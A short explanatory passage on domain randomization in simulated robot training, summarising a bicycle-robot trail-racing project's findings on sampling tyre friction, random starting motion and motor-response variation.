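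*Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) gives an example of how such combinations arise. A tyre's static friction, which resists the start of sliding, can't be lower than its dynamic friction, which acts during sliding. The standard method draws the two values independently and, if the dynamic value is too high, lowers it to equal the static one. If both values come from the same range, the two frictions are identical in half the simulated worlds. The team instead drew the dynamic value first, then the static value from the part of the range above it.

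In the same project, some variation sped up learning. When each attempt in simulation began with the bicycle in random motion, the policy learned stable forward riding almost immediately. A bicycle is hard to balance at a standstill, so a random push can put an untrained policy into a state it could hardly reach on its own. Varying the strength of the motors' control response had no clear benefit and did not improve success on the real bicycle.

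In simulation, policies trained without randomization performed about as well as those trained with it, and their average speed was only slightly lower. Those scores cannot show whether randomization helped on the real bicycle.
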